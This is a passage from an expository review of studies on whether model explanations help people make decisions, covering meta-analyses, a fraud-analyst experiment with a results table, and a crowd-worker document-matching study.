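Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, find little average benefit from adding explanations to a model's predictions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people given predictions and explanations did better than unaided people, but no better than people given predictions alone.

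Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks. People working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people alone were more accurate than the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

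An average near zero could mean that explanations help readers who can check an answer and mislead those who can't, or that explanations have no effect. We can't tell which from the pooled figures without a measure of what each study's participants knew and could check.

### Fraud analysts

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations with professionals doing their usual work. Three fraud analysts reviewed past transactions that an online retailer's model had been uncertain about. They could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They judged 500 transactions with each kind of help.

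The main measure was the revenue lost through mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers counted approving a fraudulent purchase as a loss of three times its value, and declining an honest one as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The times below include a ten-minute penalty for each transaction passed on.

| Information shown | Revenue lost (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) |
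|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. None of the three explanation methods significantly improved on the score in accuracy or revenue lost, and taken together they made the analysts slower. Explanations with random features, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in a timestamp, gave similar results, even though the analysts could tell they were poor and rated them lower.

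An earlier experiment with the same analysts had seemed more favourable to explanations. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) reported that the score alone made the analysts less accurate and that explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15 percent in the later one, and its accuracy measure counted all mistakes equally. The choice of measure matters, because LIME has the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss of revenue. With LIME, the analysts caught 39 percent of the fraud, compared with 49 percent with the score alone, although this difference was not significant.

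The later study is also weak in that it tested only three analysts, and they used the kinds of help in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the comparisons. It is still good evidence that the explanations did not help these analysts much. They could already see the transaction data and perhaps noticed the same warning signs as the model.

### Matching papers to reviewers

Scientific conferences use models to suggest reviewers for each submitted paper, and an organiser then makes the final choice. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a substitute for this task with 271 crowd workers. Participants read a short summary and had to pick which of three news articles it came from, using similarity scores from a model as a guide. On the hard questions, the articles covered similar events, and the one with the highest score was correct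 only a third of the time, no better than guessing.

With the scores alone, participants answered 46.6 percent of the hard questions correctly. Adding SHAP highlights, which marked the words that had raised or lowered the score, reduced this to 35.2 percent. Sentences picked out by a summarising program reduced it to 36.7 percent. The researchers' own method highlighted the sentences in each article closest in meaning to each sentence of the summary, regardless of how the model had reached its score. This raised accuracy to 58.6 percent, and participants answered faster.

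One summary was about a volcano in Chile, and only the right article mentioned that rivers had risen. SHAP did not visibly highlight that detail, but the researchers' method did, so a participant could compare the two sentences directly. Most people in every group said the highlights were helpful, including the groups whose accuracy had fallen.

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), two researchers involved in both projects conclude that existing explanation methods are not useful for decisions and that designers should build tools for specific tasks. The first conclusion is too broad, given how much heatmaps helped the factory workers. The second has better support, although the matching method has so far been tested on news articles with crowd workers, not with organisers choosing reviewers.
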